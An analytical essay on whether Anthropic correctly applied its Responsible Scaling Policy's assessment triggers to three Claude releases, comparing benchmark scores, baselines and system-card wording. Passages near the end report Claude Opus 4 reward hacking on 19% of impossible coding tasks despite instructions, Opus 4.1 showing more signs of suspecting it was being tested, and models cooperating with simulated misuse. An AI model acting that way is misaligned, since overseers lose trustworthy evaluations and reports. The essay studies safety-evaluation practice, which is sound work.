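The upgraded model would also be less than 4x ahead of Claude 3 Opus. In June, Anthropic found that the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet was less than 4x ahead of Opus under v1.0, which counted improvements from finetuning as well as pretraining toward effective compute. Unless finetuning had made the original worse, its pretraining alone was less than 4x ahead, and the same would be true of an upgraded model built on it.

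On the broad reading, the finished model's scores count, and whether a gain is below 4x depends on how much each test score rises when training compute doubles. If every doubling raises a score by the same amount, a gain is below 4x only when it is smaller than the gain from two doublings.

| Test | Claude 3 Opus | Original Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Points per doubling needed to stay below 4x over the original | Points per doubling needed to stay below 4x over Opus |
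|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 22.2% | 33.4% | 49.0% | more than 7.8 | more than 13.4 |
| Internal coding test | 38% | 64% | 78% | more than 7.0 | more than 20.0 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 60.1% | 71.1% | 78.3% | more than 3.6 | more than 9.1 |
| GPQA | 50.4% | 59.4% | 65.0% | more than 2.8 | more than 7.3 |
| MMLU | 88.2% | 90.4% | 90.5% | more than 0.05 | more than 1.15 |

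Anthropic hasn't published how many points each benchmark gains per doubling of effective compute. At 5 points per doubling, the figure in the earlier toy example, the upgrade's SWE-bench gain over the original would equal an 8.7x increase in effective compute, and its GPQA gain would equal 2.2x. The upgrade could therefore cross the 4x threshold if the average favoured coding, but stay under it if the average favoured science. Compared with Claude 3 Opus, the upgrade would stay below 4x on the coding tests only if scores rose very steeply with compute.

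The compute criterion probably supports Anthropic's statement, but mostly because Effective Compute doesn't capture some kinds of improvement. Anthropic attributed the model's gains in risky areas to better training and elicitation, which fits a modest gain in Effective Compute. The six-month criterion is meant to catch improvements of that kind.

### What the US and UK institutes found

Anthropic also gave early access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and to the US and UK governments' AI Safety Institutes. The institutes tested a pre-release version of the model on biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, and checked how well its safeguards held up. They shared their first findings with Anthropic before the release.

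US AISI and UK AISI's joint test is useful for judging how much the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet had improved, because they ran many of the same tasks on the original version. They had tuned their setup, including the prompts and software tools, specifically for these two versions, so comparing them is fairer than making a comparison with another company's model.

In biology, the US institute tested the upgraded model on five of the eight parts of LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. For two of those parts, it let the model write and run Python code. With that help, the model did slightly better than human experts at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences, and better than the original model. It was about level with the experts at reading data tables, but well behind them at planning molecular cloning, troubleshooting lab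 protocols and interpreting figures.

These questions are about ordinary research skills, and the institute said it hadn't tested knowledge of biological weapons. The UK institute did not publish its findings on biology.

To test the model's cyberattack skills, the UK institute used 47 capture-the-flag challenges. Of these, 32 were private, which lowers the chance that the model had seen them in training. Experts rated each challenge's difficulty. The model got ten attempts at each challenge and needed to succeed only once.

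| UK institute's cyber challenges | Original Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert level (29 challenges) | 82% | 90% |
| Cybersecurity apprentice level (14 challenges) | 29% | 36% |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities, non-expert level (17 challenges) | 59% | 82% |

An apprentice here is someone with one to three years of professional experience. The two versions differed by one challenge out of 14 at that level and by about two out of 29 at the non-expert level. The clearest improvement was in exploiting vulnerabilities, where the upgraded model solved four more of the easier challenges. The two versions did about equally well at finding vulnerabilities in the easier challenges, and the upgraded model's lead on the harder ones was within the margin of error.

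The US institute ran 40 challenges from public competitions. The upgraded model solved 32.5% of them in ten attempts, slightly less than the 35% solved by the best other model in the comparison.

Except for that jump in exploiting vulnerabilities, this looks like an incremental upgrade. The institutes' results are probably better evidence than SWE-bench of whether the model had become more dangerous, since hacking is closer to the harms in the RSP than fixing bugs in Python projects is. But US AISI and UK AISI warned against treating their findings as an indication that the model was safe to release. They had limited time, and they expected users to find ways to get more out of the model.

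We also learn little from the institutes' comparison if the baseline was Claude 3 Opus. They didn't include Opus, so they measured only the most recent part of the improvement over it.

### A new policy a week before release

Since a full round of tests takes about a month, Anthropic probably did much of this testing while v1.0 was still in force. The new policy has no transition rule for work already under way.

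The addendum shows signs of both versions of the policy. Anthropic cites v2.0 in the reference list and concludes that the model "does not require ASL-3 safeguards", which matches v2.0, where an ASL is a set of protections. In June it had classified the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an "ASL-2 model", as was common under v1.0. But the addendum also uses the expression "full evaluation protocol", which doesn't appear in v2.0, where the term is "comprehensive assessment". "Evaluation Protocol" is a section heading in v1.0, and Anthropic had used the same expression in June.

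The statement is no easier to explain under the old policy. Version 1.0 had the same 4x threshold but also required tests every three months, and the 124-day gap was longer than that. Even counting from the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the next round was due by about 20 September.

Anthropic may have tested the upgraded model as part of that scheduled round. It doesn't say which model it was evaluating when it finished three days late. Those evaluations could have been the June tests, a separate round in September, or the tests of the upgraded model itself.

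The simplest explanation of the October sentence is that Anthropic reused its wording and reasoning from June, and that "did not trigger" meant "less than 4x". At the time of the June decision, 108 days had passed since the release of Claude 3 Opus, also more than three months, yet Anthropic described its tests as not formally required and mentioned only the 4x trigger. It apparently thought that only the compute threshold could trigger the full protocol, and either treated elapsed time separately or overlooked it.

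Under v2.0 that reasoning was incomplete, because six months had become enough by itself to trigger a comprehensive assessment. If Claude 3 Opus was the baseline, the six months had run out on 4 September, before the rule existed, so the model would have met the trigger on the day the policy took effect. Anthropic aimed to finish an assessment within about a month of the trigger, which would have been mid-November. It could therefore have released the model on 22 October without missing that target, although v2.0 also required a finding that the model was far enough from the thresholds before deployment.

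### How well the published reason fits the two criteria

Anthropic's statement about the compute criterion is plausible but gives no supporting detail. The cutoff date, the flat MMLU scores and the institutes' cyber results all fit a gain of less than 4x over the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Given the June finding, they also fit a gain of less than 4x over Claude 3 Opus if only pretraining counts. The coding scores leave it unclear whether the gain stayed below 4x if the criterion is read more broadly.

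Anthropic gave no reason for its statement about the six-month criterion. The statement is correct if the baseline was the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but hard to reconcile with Anthropic's wording in v2.0 if the baseline was Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic might reasonably have considered the June tests equivalent to a comprehensive assessment, since they covered the same risk areas and included outside testers. But it never said so, and in June it had named Claude 3 Opus as the model that got the full protocol.

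## What reasons did Anthropic give for fully assessing Claude 3.7 Sonnet?

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it no longer presented its tests as voluntary. It wrote in the system card that the RSP "requires comprehensive safety evaluations prior to releasing frontier models" and listed three areas: CBRN weapons, cybersecurity and autonomous capabilities. Anthropic gave no other reason in the card for running a full round of tests.

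RSP v2.0, the version then in force, required a comprehensive assessment only for models that were "notably more capable" than the baseline model. Neither of the two criteria for "notably more capable" mentions releases or frontier models.

The sentence in the card is also stricter about cyberattacks than the policy is. In v2.0, Anthropic promised to test for the ability to carry them out "either pre- or post-deployment", so it could have released the model before running the cyber tests.

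The sentence may be shorthand, with "frontier models" meaning models that meet the "notably more capable" standard. In effect, v2.0 does require comprehensive testing of those models before release. But the reader still doesn't know why Claude 3.7 Sonnet met the standard.

In October, however, Anthropic had tested two models under its commitment to "all frontier models" but said that neither had triggered the full protocol. A model could therefore be a frontier model in Anthropic's sense without triggering the full protocol. Anthropic repeated the October commitment word for word at the end of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, but left out the part about triggers.

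The card's reference list dates the RSP to September 2023, when v1.0 came out. This is probably a leftover citation, since the card uses v2.0's thresholds. v1.0 wouldn't explain the sentence anyway, because releases didn't trigger its tests either.

### Looking for a trigger

The card's text doesn't contain the phrase "notably more capable", a figure for Effective Compute or the name of a baseline model. The closest thing to a trigger for a full assessment is a remark about "a model with increased capabilities relevant to the capability threshold". Anthropic used it to explain why its teams needed extra rounds of review. The teams already had the first test results by then, so the remark can't explain why they started testing.

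Anthropic's other public pages don't identify the trigger either. Its policy updates page has no entry between 15 October 2024 and 31 March 2025. Anthropic (2026) summarizes each model's testing in its Transparency Hub, but the summary for Claude 3.7 Sonnet repeats the sentence about frontier models without naming a trigger. In the summary for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, Anthropic does state that the model did not meet the "notably more capable" threshold.

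Explaining an exemption more carefully than a full assessment makes some sense, since people are more likely to complain about missing tests than about extra ones. Section 3.1 of the policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish a reason in either case. Still, stating what triggered the full assessment would have shown how Anthropic applied its definition, including which model it used as the baseline and whether it counted gains from post-training.

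### Had six months passed?

The six-month criterion is the easiest for outsiders to check, though whether it was met again depends on the baseline. The intervals start from the release dates, as before.

| Baseline model | Release date | Days until 24 February 2025 | Six months end on | Six-month criterion met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 March 2024 | 357 | 4 September 2024 | Yes |
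| Original Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 249 | 20 December 2024 | Yes |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22 October 2024 | 125 | 22 April 2025 | No |

The criterion was met unless Anthropic counted its October tests as a comprehensive assessment. Its statement that the upgraded model "did not trigger the full evaluation protocol" suggests that it did not count them. But the baseline is the last model that "underwent" a comprehensive assessment, so a voluntary one would also have made the upgraded model the new baseline.

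Six months had probably not passed even counting from the start of testing. With the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the baseline, Anthropic would have had to start testing that model by 24 August for six months to have passed by 24 February. That is two months before the model's release, but a round of tests takes only about a month.

If the baseline was one of the two older models, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also due for an assessment, because the policy covers existing models too. With the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the baseline, that assessment became due on 20 December, and Anthropic's target of about a month gave it until roughly 20 January. The tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet could have covered both models, because if the newer and generally stronger model was safely below the thresholds, the older one presumably was too. Anthropic can't have tested even the earliest snapshot much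 before the end of 2024, since the training data runs through November. It isn't clear from the card whether Anthropic finished by 20 January.

### Discretion or routine

The RSO could also have ordered the assessment even if neither criterion was met. Anthropic lists the RSO among those who oversee the choice of safeguards, but doesn't mention such an order. This explanation could apply to any model, and outsiders can't test it.

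Alternatively, Anthropic may have planned to test every major release in full. In the card, it calls the process its "standard capability assessment". It also began testing early snapshots during training, before anyone knew how the finished model would score. It did this partly to adapt the tests to extended thinking and partly to avoid technical problems later.

Early testing fits well with a planned assessment and with the six-month criterion, since that date is known in advance. It fits less well with a preliminary assessment that found a 4x gain by comparing a finished model with the baseline. However, Anthropic had planned to track Effective Compute during pretraining, so it could have seen such a gain before most of the finetuning.

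Routine testing probably best explains the card's wording. The policy would have required the assessment anyway under two of the three possible baselines.

### How Anthropic ran the assessment

The six snapshots were the early version, two "helpful-only" versions without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, two candidates for release, and the final model. Testing throughout training was new for Anthropic. The company generally repeated all the tests on each snapshot, but gave priority to the later ones, which were more like the model it would release.

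Some snapshots did better on CBRN tests and others on cyber or autonomy tests, so Anthropic used the highest score that any snapshot had achieved for the final Capability Report. This is cautious, because further finetuning might bring back an ability that the final version had partly lost. It also means the chief executive and the RSO may have seen higher scores than the public did, since the card mostly gives results for the final model.

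In their extra rounds of review, the Frontier Red Team and the Alignment Stress Testing team repeatedly revised their analyses and challenged each other's assumptions. Anthropic also consulted outside experts on the final results and drew on pre-release tests by the US and UK government institutes. It gave both institutes and METR the report for comment. The Frontier Red Team then issued a final report, the stress testers gave feedback on it, and the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decided that ASL-2 was still enough.

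*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical post written when RSP v2.0 came out, objected that the decision procedure "isn't much more than CEO and RSO decide" and called for strong third-party auditing. An Anthropic employee replied that no outside organisation could yet carry out such an audit. Someone from METR answered that METR had some capacity, though limited, and that the bigger obstacle was whether labs would share access and information.

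In the February assessment, a separate team had the job of finding faults in the evidence and did so repeatedly. But that team also works for Anthropic, and the two officers still made the final decision.

### The results

Anthropic considers some of its CBRN thresholds and results too sensitive to publish. The table shows the main public scores, with Anthropic's thresholds for concern where it published them.

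| Test | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Mark for concern | Compared with the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-planning trial, outside participants | 50% with the model, 24% without | 80% average | Comparable |
| Weapons-planning trial, Anthropic employees | 57% with the model, 27% without | 80% average | Comparable |
| Long virology task | 69.7% | Above 80% indicates ASL-3, below 50% rules it out | Not stated |
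| Virology questions with images | Above the human baseline | Expert level in every subfield | Comparable |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Beat experts on 17 of 33 | 27 of 33 | Similar |
| Four parts of LAB-Bench | Not stated | Human level on all four | Slightly better |
| Hard SWE-bench Verified tasks | 9.65 of 42 on average | More than 21 of 42 | Not stated |
| Data deduplication task | 4 of 30 attempts succeeded | 6 of 30 | Both typically scored just above a trivial solution |
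| Four RE-Bench research engineering tasks | 0.24, where an expert scores 1 | Not stated | Slightly better, within the noise |
| Anthropic's easy cyber challenges | 13 of 23 | Not stated | Up from 11 |
| Anthropic's medium cyber challenges | 4 of 13 | Not stated | Up from 2 |
| Cybench, a public set of cyber challenges | 15 of 34 | Not stated | Up from 14 |

In the planning trials, one Anthropic employee scored 91% with the model's help, but the 80% mark applied to the group average. The overall increase was about 2.1 times. To reach Anthropic's limit of 2.8 times, the average score with the model would have had to be about 67% for the outside participants (2.8 × 24) and 76% for the employees (2.8 × 27).

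Anthropic's rule required more evaluation because the score on the long virology task was inconclusive. No single automated test was decisive. Anthropic relied mainly on the planning trials, in which every plan still had critical failures, and on the experts who had put questions to the model. Some experts thought it made too many critical mistakes to get someone through the whole process, while others noticed clear improvements in parts of its knowledge.

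Anthropic picked 42 software engineering tasks from SWE-bench that would take an engineer more than an hour, and the model solved fewer than half as many as it needed to reach the threshold. The data deduplication result was closer to its threshold. The model succeeded in 13% of attempts, and Anthropic needed the rate to stay under 20% to rule out the ability to do two- to eight-hour tasks.

Anthropic also had a written rule about when to run its hardest cyber challenges. It would run them if the model solved medium challenges in attacks across networks, attacks on remote servers and at least one other category, or if experts decided that the model would significantly help unsophisticated attackers. The model solved none of the medium challenges in the first two categories, so Anthropic didn't run the hardest ones. Readers can check that decision against the scores, except for the experts'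 judgment. The card has no comparable rule and result for the decision to run the whole assessment.

One reader of the card, who asked a related question about the thresholds, hoped that later versions of the RSP would commit Anthropic to numbers. The card gives many numerical marks, such as 80% in the planning trials and 27 of 33 on the knowledge questions, but the RSP describes the weapons threshold only in words.

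### Mowshowitz's review

In *Time to Welcome Claude 3.7*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes long reviews of AI releases, accepted the assessment's conclusion that the model was safe to release under ASL-2, but thought it was getting close to the next level. He wrote that the planning results were below Anthropic's limit, "but not by all that much", and that scores on AI benchmarks tend to climb quickly once they start to rise.

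He also worried that the participants had less scaffolding than people would soon have. This concern is reasonable because participants could use any software they liked, but Anthropic gave them no help with choosing or using tools. If better scaffolding arrived soon after the trials, the 2.1x figure would be too low by an unknown amount.

Mowshowitz saw little progress over the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on most of the biology tests he didn't discuss individually. He still praised the work as a more serious effort than he had seen from other labs, and wanted those labs to copy the practice of testing several snapshots and reporting the highest score. The post appears with no reply from Anthropic to his criticism of the testing.

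Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had tested the six snapshots "as per the RSP", but the assessment procedure in v2.0 of the policy doesn't require this, and Anthropic presented it as a new approach for this release. The mistake is easy to make because the system card describes the policy's requirements and Anthropic's own additions side by side.

### Did the model gain 4x?

The case for a gain in Effective Compute is stronger for Claude 3.7 Sonnet than it was for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October. Unlike that model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a new knowledge cutoff, the end of October 2024, so Anthropic had probably either pretrained a new model or continued pretraining an old one on newer data. There was probably something new to measure even on the narrow reading of Effective Compute, which counts only the pretrained model.

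The early snapshot with minimal finetuning would have been the most useful for this purpose, because Anthropic could have compared it with a similar snapshot of the baseline model without differences in post-training distorting the result. Anthropic published no separate scores for the early snapshot.

The scores Anthropic did publish don't suggest a large improvement over the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two models scored about the same on the virology questions with images and were only one challenge apart on Cybench. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 4x ahead, one would expect two doublings' worth of improvement on any test where the older model had room to improve, and it had plenty of room on Cybench.

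Whether the cyber results cross the threshold also depends on the choice of tests. Using the invented figure of 5 percentage points per doubling from the earlier toy example, the 2.9-point gain on Cybench equals about 1.5x, far below the threshold. On Anthropic's own 36 easy and medium challenges, the total rose from 13 to 17. That gain of 11.1 points equals about 4.7x, which is above the threshold but depends on just four extra challenges.

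There are several reasons not to read too much into the flat biology scores:

- Some of the tests may have been too easy to show a gain. Anthropic considered LAB-Bench saturated and no longer accepted it as a way of ruling out ASL-3.
- The published comparisons are with the previous release, which may not have been the baseline. If the baseline was Claude 3 Opus and finetuning counts, the gain includes everything Anthropic had added since March 2024. A 4x gain would then be much easier to reach.
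- Much of the improvement that Anthropic described in biology came from people's judgments, which don't count toward the compute criterion.

The last of these also helps explain why Anthropic could report "improved performance in all domains" when several of the biology scores were about the same as before. Each domain is broad, so a model can improve in biology without improving on every biology test. Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave better advice at key steps, made fewer mistakes at critical ones and coped with longer conversations. The RSO and the chief executive may also have seen clearer gains in the highest scores from the six snapshots.

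Extended thinking, the model's main new feature, seems to have made little difference in biology. Giving the model more time to think improved its score on only one of the four LAB-Bench parts. On the weapons knowledge questions, graders noticed that thinking often didn't improve the answer.

So the public results don't rule out a 4x gain, but they give little reason to think one triggered the assessment. If the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the baseline, Anthropic quite possibly tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet in full even though it met neither criterion.

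### The warning about the next model

Anthropic concluded that the model was far enough from the ASL-3 thresholds, but it still sped up work on monitoring and on classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for harmful requests and answers. It also warned of a "substantial probability" that the next model would need ASL-3 safeguards, and said it was publishing this warning partly because most other leading developers might soon face similar difficulties with their own tests.

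A preliminary assessment might well have missed how close Claude 3.7 Sonnet was to a threshold, because it measures how far a model has moved from the baseline. In the planning trials, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the older model may already have been nearly as close. If Anthropic had looked only for a large gain on automated tests, it could have found a modest improvement and stopped there, without running the planning trials or interviewing experts.

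The warning proved right for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025 under ASL-3, the first time it had used that standard. It released Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time but kept it under ASL-2. According to the summary on Anthropic's Transparency Hub, participants in a new planning trial averaged 25% without a model, 42% with Sonnet 4 (about 1.7 times as high) and 63% with Opus 4 (about 2.5 times as high).

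Opus 4's result in the trial was still below both marks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an average of 80% and a 2.8-fold increase. But Opus 4 had also done better on several other tests, and Anthropic decided that it could no longer rule out the need for ASL-3. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 had definitely reached the threshold, but the RSP's burden of proof did not require that.

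## Why did Anthropic say Claude Opus 4.1 needed no full assessment?

Anthropic said Claude Opus 4.1 met neither criterion for being "notably more capable" than Claude Opus 4. It made this argument in four short paragraphs of its *System Card Addendum* (2025), released with the model on 5 August. The addendum restates the two criteria, quotes the clause under which "no further testing is necessary", and concludes that Anthropic did not have to run new RSP evaluations.

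Anthropic explained its decision on Opus 4.1 more clearly than its decision on either Sonnet release. It named the baseline model and covered both criteria, so readers could check each step.

The August document for Claude Opus 4.1 also described the policy more accurately than Anthropic had in May. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 repeats the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card's statement that the RSP requires comprehensive evaluations before the release of frontier models. By that rule, Opus 4.1 would have needed a full assessment, unless Anthropic didn't count its best coding model as a frontier model. In the closing sections, Anthropic committed to regular safety testing of "all our frontier models" in May, but only of "our frontier models" in August. Dropping "all" is consistent with the exemption, though it may just have been an edit.

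### How the paraphrase compares with the policy

Anthropic quoted the exemption clause exactly but paraphrased the criteria.

| Point | RSP v2.2 | Addendum |
|---|---|---|
| Compute criterion | "notably more performant on automated tests" | "notably more capable on automated tests" |
| Size of the gain | 4x or more in Effective Compute, with a footnote defining the term | 4x or more in effective compute, with no definition |
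| Six-month criterion | Six months' worth of methods, measured in calendar time | Six months' worth of methods |
| The RSO's discretion | The RSO may order a comprehensive assessment | Not mentioned |

Replacing "performant", which refers to test scores, with "capable", which could refer to anything the model can do, makes the definition slightly circular. A model now counts as notably more capable if it is notably more capable on automated tests. The change has no practical effect because the threshold is 4x in both versions.

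The policy measures the six months of finetuning in calendar time, so Anthropic only has to check the date. The addendum leaves out calendar time, and someone who read only the addendum might think that Anthropic had weighed all the finetuning behind Opus 4.1 and judged it to be less than six months' worth.

The missing sentence about the RSO matters more. It comes directly before the clause Anthropic quoted from section 3.1, so to fully justify an exemption, Anthropic has to show that the model meets neither criterion and that the RSO hasn't ordered an assessment anyway. The RSO evidently didn't order one for Opus 4.1, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the RSO considered it.

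### Seventy-five days

Opus 4 launched on 22 May 2025, according to TIME (Perrigo, 2025). Opus 4.1 followed 75 days later, before the six-month mark on 22 November.

The baseline for Opus 4.1 is clearly Opus 4, whereas for the two Sonnet releases, whether six months had passed depended on which baseline was used. Even counting from the start of Opus 4's testing, six months had almost certainly not passed by 5 August. Anthropic would have had to start testing by 5 February, but it trained Opus 4 on web data running up to March 2025. Even if testing began on 1 March, only 157 days had passed.

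Anthropic had assessed Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 together in May, and the policy doesn't specify which model is the baseline in that case. The choice doesn't affect the date, but it could affect the compute criterion. It also changes the measured improvement. On a long virology task, Opus 4.1 scored 0.86, compared with 0.84 for Opus 4 and 0.55 for Sonnet 4. Opus 4 was the sensible choice because Opus 4.1 is an updated version of it and the safety argument for one has to cover the other.

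### A conclusion without a number

The addendum states Anthropic's conclusion on the compute criterion but doesn't explain how Anthropic reached it. It gives no Effective Compute figure and doesn't list the datasets such a figure would be based on.

The conclusion is still plausible. Anthropic writes that it expected Opus 4.1 to behave much like Opus 4 because of how it built the new model. That suggests new post-training on the same pretrained model, though Anthropic doesn't confirm it. The better reading of the policy is that Effective Compute covers only the pretrained model. If that reading is right and the two models share a pretrained model, Opus 4.1 had no more Effective Compute than Opus 4, and Anthropic could have known this without running any tests.

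The pace of progress also suggests that Opus 4.1 fell short of the 4x criterion. At Anthropic's estimate of 35-fold growth a year for the leading models, 75 days would bring about a 2.1x increase (35^(75/365)), and a 4x increase would take nearly five months. To meet the criterion, Opus 4.1 would have had to improve about twice as fast as the historical average, on a logarithmic scale. That is possible, but unexpected for a release numbered as a minor upgrade.

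Claude Opus 4.1 made small gains on public benchmarks. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI models, compared Anthropic's figures and found that the score had risen from 72.5% to 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified and from 39.2% to 43.3% on Terminal-Bench, which tests work in a computer's command line. He thought the version number described the improvement accurately.

One customer, the coding platform Windsurf, reported a larger improvement. In Anthropic's product announcement, Windsurf says Opus 4.1 beat Opus 4 by one standard deviation on its test of junior developer work, about the same leap as from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had fully assessed. If this result is right, two upgrades of similar practical size received very different amounts of testing. But it doesn't show that Opus 4.1 needed a full assessment, since it is one company's result on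 its own test, and Anthropic chose to include it.

### What the voluntary tests found

Anthropic ran automated tests anyway, "to track capability progression and validate our safety assumptions". It focused on showing that Opus 4.1 was well below the level that would require ASL-4, and it published Opus 4's scores alongside Opus 4.1's.

| Test | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4 | Anthropic's mark for concern |
|---|---|---|---|
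| Hard SWE-bench Verified tasks | 18.4 of 42 | 16.6 of 42 | More than 21 |
| Cybench | 18 of 35 | 16 of 35 | None |
| Creative biology | 0.48 | 0.47 | No clear mark |
| Long virology task 1 | 0.86 | 0.84 | Above 0.80 indicates ASL-3 |
| Long virology task 2 | 0.67 | 0.72 | Above 0.80 indicates ASL-3 |
| Speeding up a kernel, a small performance-critical program | 58.47x | 72.65x | Up to 100x, depending on the variant |
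| Forecasting a time series (error, lower is better) | 6.541 | 6.15 | An expert's error, not published |
| Text-based reinforcement learning (RL) | 0.425 | 0.625 | 0.9 |
| Speeding up language model training | 2.837x | 2.993x | 4x |
| Training a four-legged agent to move | 1.183 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Writing a compiler, basic tests | 74.4% | 64.44% | 90% |
| Writing a compiler, advanced tests | 6.81% | 9.44% | 90% |

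In the text-based RL task, the model writes software that helps a weaker model do better. The four-legged agent passed the threshold in only one of 30 trials, and Anthropic had seen the same result with Opus 4.

Opus 4.1's biology results hardly differed from Opus 4's. On the four parts of LAB-Bench, Opus 4.1 gained one or two points on three and lost two points on interpreting figures, the only part where Opus 4 had scored below human level. It did slightly better on two of six computational biology tasks, in which the model analyses pathogens with specialist software.

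Coding improved more. On the hard SWE-bench tasks, Opus 4 had fallen 4.4 problems short of the threshold for the software engineering checkpoint, and Opus 4.1 made up 1.8 of those, or about 40% of the gap. Passing would not have required stronger safeguards, because Opus 4.1 already had the ASL-3 security that Anthropic wanted in place by the time a model reached that checkpoint.

Opus 4.1 did worse than its predecessor on six of the seven measures in the table for the AI research tasks. Anthropic describes its scores as slightly lower in a few cases, which understates a fall from 0.625 to 0.425. But several of these figures are the best result from a set of runs, so one lucky run can change them a lot. Opus 4.1 probably wasn't worse at AI research, and the tests are more likely too noisy to detect a small change in either direction.

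### How much do the scores vary by themselves?

Anthropic published two sets of scores for Opus 4, one in May and one in August. The model's creative biology score was 0.45 in the first and 0.47 in the second. That difference is twice as large as the one between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and both are far inside the margin of error of 0.09.

Opus 4's Cybench results also varied. Anthropic reported that it solved 22 of 39 challenges in May and 16 of 35 in August. Both times, a challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 30 attempts. If the 35 challenges all came from the original 39, leaving out four could have lowered the count only to 18, so at least two challenges that Opus 4 had solved in May counted as unsolved in August. Opus 4.1's lead over Opus 4 was also two challenges.

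The differences between the models are mostly too small to distinguish from noise. This supports Anthropic's decision, because a dramatic improvement would probably have been visible despite the noise, though a moderate one might not have been.

Retesting the older model also exposed mistakes. Anthropic discovered that in May it had incorrectly displayed some scores for a test in which models try to design DNA fragments that get past the screening of companies that make DNA to order. The error affected two of the criteria, and at the time Anthropic had attributed the newer models' lower scores on one of them to the way those models approached molecular biology. Anthropic also corrected a figure for reward hacking, where a model exploits a loophole to pass a task without solving it. When told not to cheat, Opus 4 had cheated on 19% of a set of impossible coding tasks, not the 5% Anthropic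 had originally reported.

The full assessment of Opus 4 therefore contained at least one error in its RSP results, which Anthropic reported after running tests that it didn't think the policy required. Exempting a new model from a full assessment relies on the baseline model's results being sound, and a small round of repeat tests can check whether they are.

### Shorter tests of behaviour

Anthropic also shortened its safety tests outside the RSP. It tested refusals only in English, and found that Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of harmful requests, up from 97.27% for Opus 4. In the alignment assessment, an auditing agent based on Opus 4 held 1,160 simulated conversations with each model, many of them in extreme scenarios. Opus 4.1 cooperated with serious misuse about 25% less often than Opus 4.

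That improvement could make the capability tests harder to interpret. In the addendum, Anthropic doesn't say whether it ran the RSP tests on versions without safety training, as a comprehensive assessment requires. If it used the released model, a greater tendency to refuse could have lowered some of the biology and cyber scores. The effect may not have been large, since in May the released versions did better than those without safety training on the first virology task.

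Anthropic also saw slightly more signs that the model suspected it was being tested, and called this concerning because it could make assessments less valid. The increase appeared only in scenarios with obvious clues, and it only brought Opus 4.1 up to Sonnet 4's low level.

### What Anthropic left out

The automated tests took fewer resources than the rest of the Opus 4 assessment. For Opus 4.1, Anthropic skipped all the tests that needed human participants and some that didn't.

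| Left out for Opus 4.1 | What it had contributed for Opus 4 |
|---|---|
| Weapons-planning trial | Scores about 2.5 times as high with the model, too close to the limit to rule out ASL-3 |
| Expert questioning for ASL-3 | Deloitte's experts saw substantially more risk in parts of the weapons pathway, but also critical errors |
| Expert questioning for ASL-4 | A specialist spent two days on weapons ideas and design, and found that the model was unlikely to help experts to a worrying degree |
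| Internal AI Research Evaluation Suite 2 | A score of 0.355, where anything below 0.6 rules out AI R&D-4 |
| Survey of Anthropic staff | None of four researchers thought that the model could replace a junior researcher |
| New tests by government partners | The US and UK institutes had tested for weapons, cyber and autonomy risks |

Anthropic skipped most of these tests because it wanted quick, reproducible results, which trials with people don't provide. It argued that the government institutes' findings on Opus 4 were still relevant because Opus 4.1 was only incrementally better.

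That reason doesn't explain the omission of Suite 2, which is automated and which a model scoring 0.355 against a mark of 0.6 hasn't outgrown. Anthropic had also written in May that failing this suite was strong evidence against a model having reached AI R&D-4. The only reason Anthropic gives for the omission is that Opus 4.1 was an incremental release. There may also have been a technical reason. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 had both scored below Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the suite, and in May Anthropic was still trying to find out why. It suspected that it had tuned the prompts too closely to the older model. Unless Anthropic had fixed that problem by August, the suite wouldn't have been much use.

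Anthropic also gave low priority to tests it considered saturated, meaning that a model had already passed the threshold for concern. This makes sense if the model gets nearly everything right, but a model can pass the threshold while still failing most of the time. In May, Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 attempts (33%) at the data deduplication task. The threshold was 20%, so Anthropic stopped using the task to rule out the ability to do two- to eight-hour tasks. The task could still have measured an improvement, such as a rise from 33% to 60%, but it doesn't appear in the August results.

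Anthropic had also said that the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not trigger the full protocol, but that model was tested more thoroughly than Claude Opus 4.1, including through manual probing and early access for the US and UK institutes. By August 2025, Anthropic was testing an exempt model less, even though its models had become considerably more capable.

### Do the tests support the exemption?

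Anthropic called these tests voluntary, but section 3.1 requires it to find out somehow whether a model is notably more capable. The August tests, which were automated and compared the model with its baseline, look like the preliminary assessment meant to find this out.

Anthropic may have already carried out a preliminary assessment without publishing it. It might have tracked Effective Compute during training, or just noted that Opus 4.1 used the same pretrained model. In that case, the published tests were voluntary, as Anthropic said. If there was no earlier check, these tests were the preliminary assessment, and Anthropic was wrong to call them voluntary.

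The addendum is ambiguous about whether the exemption rested partly on test results. In the introduction, Anthropic concludes that the model is exempt and then says that it tested the model "nevertheless". Later it uses the comparison with Opus 4 to support its argument that the improvements are "incremental rather than transformative", and says the results are consistent with a model below the threshold.

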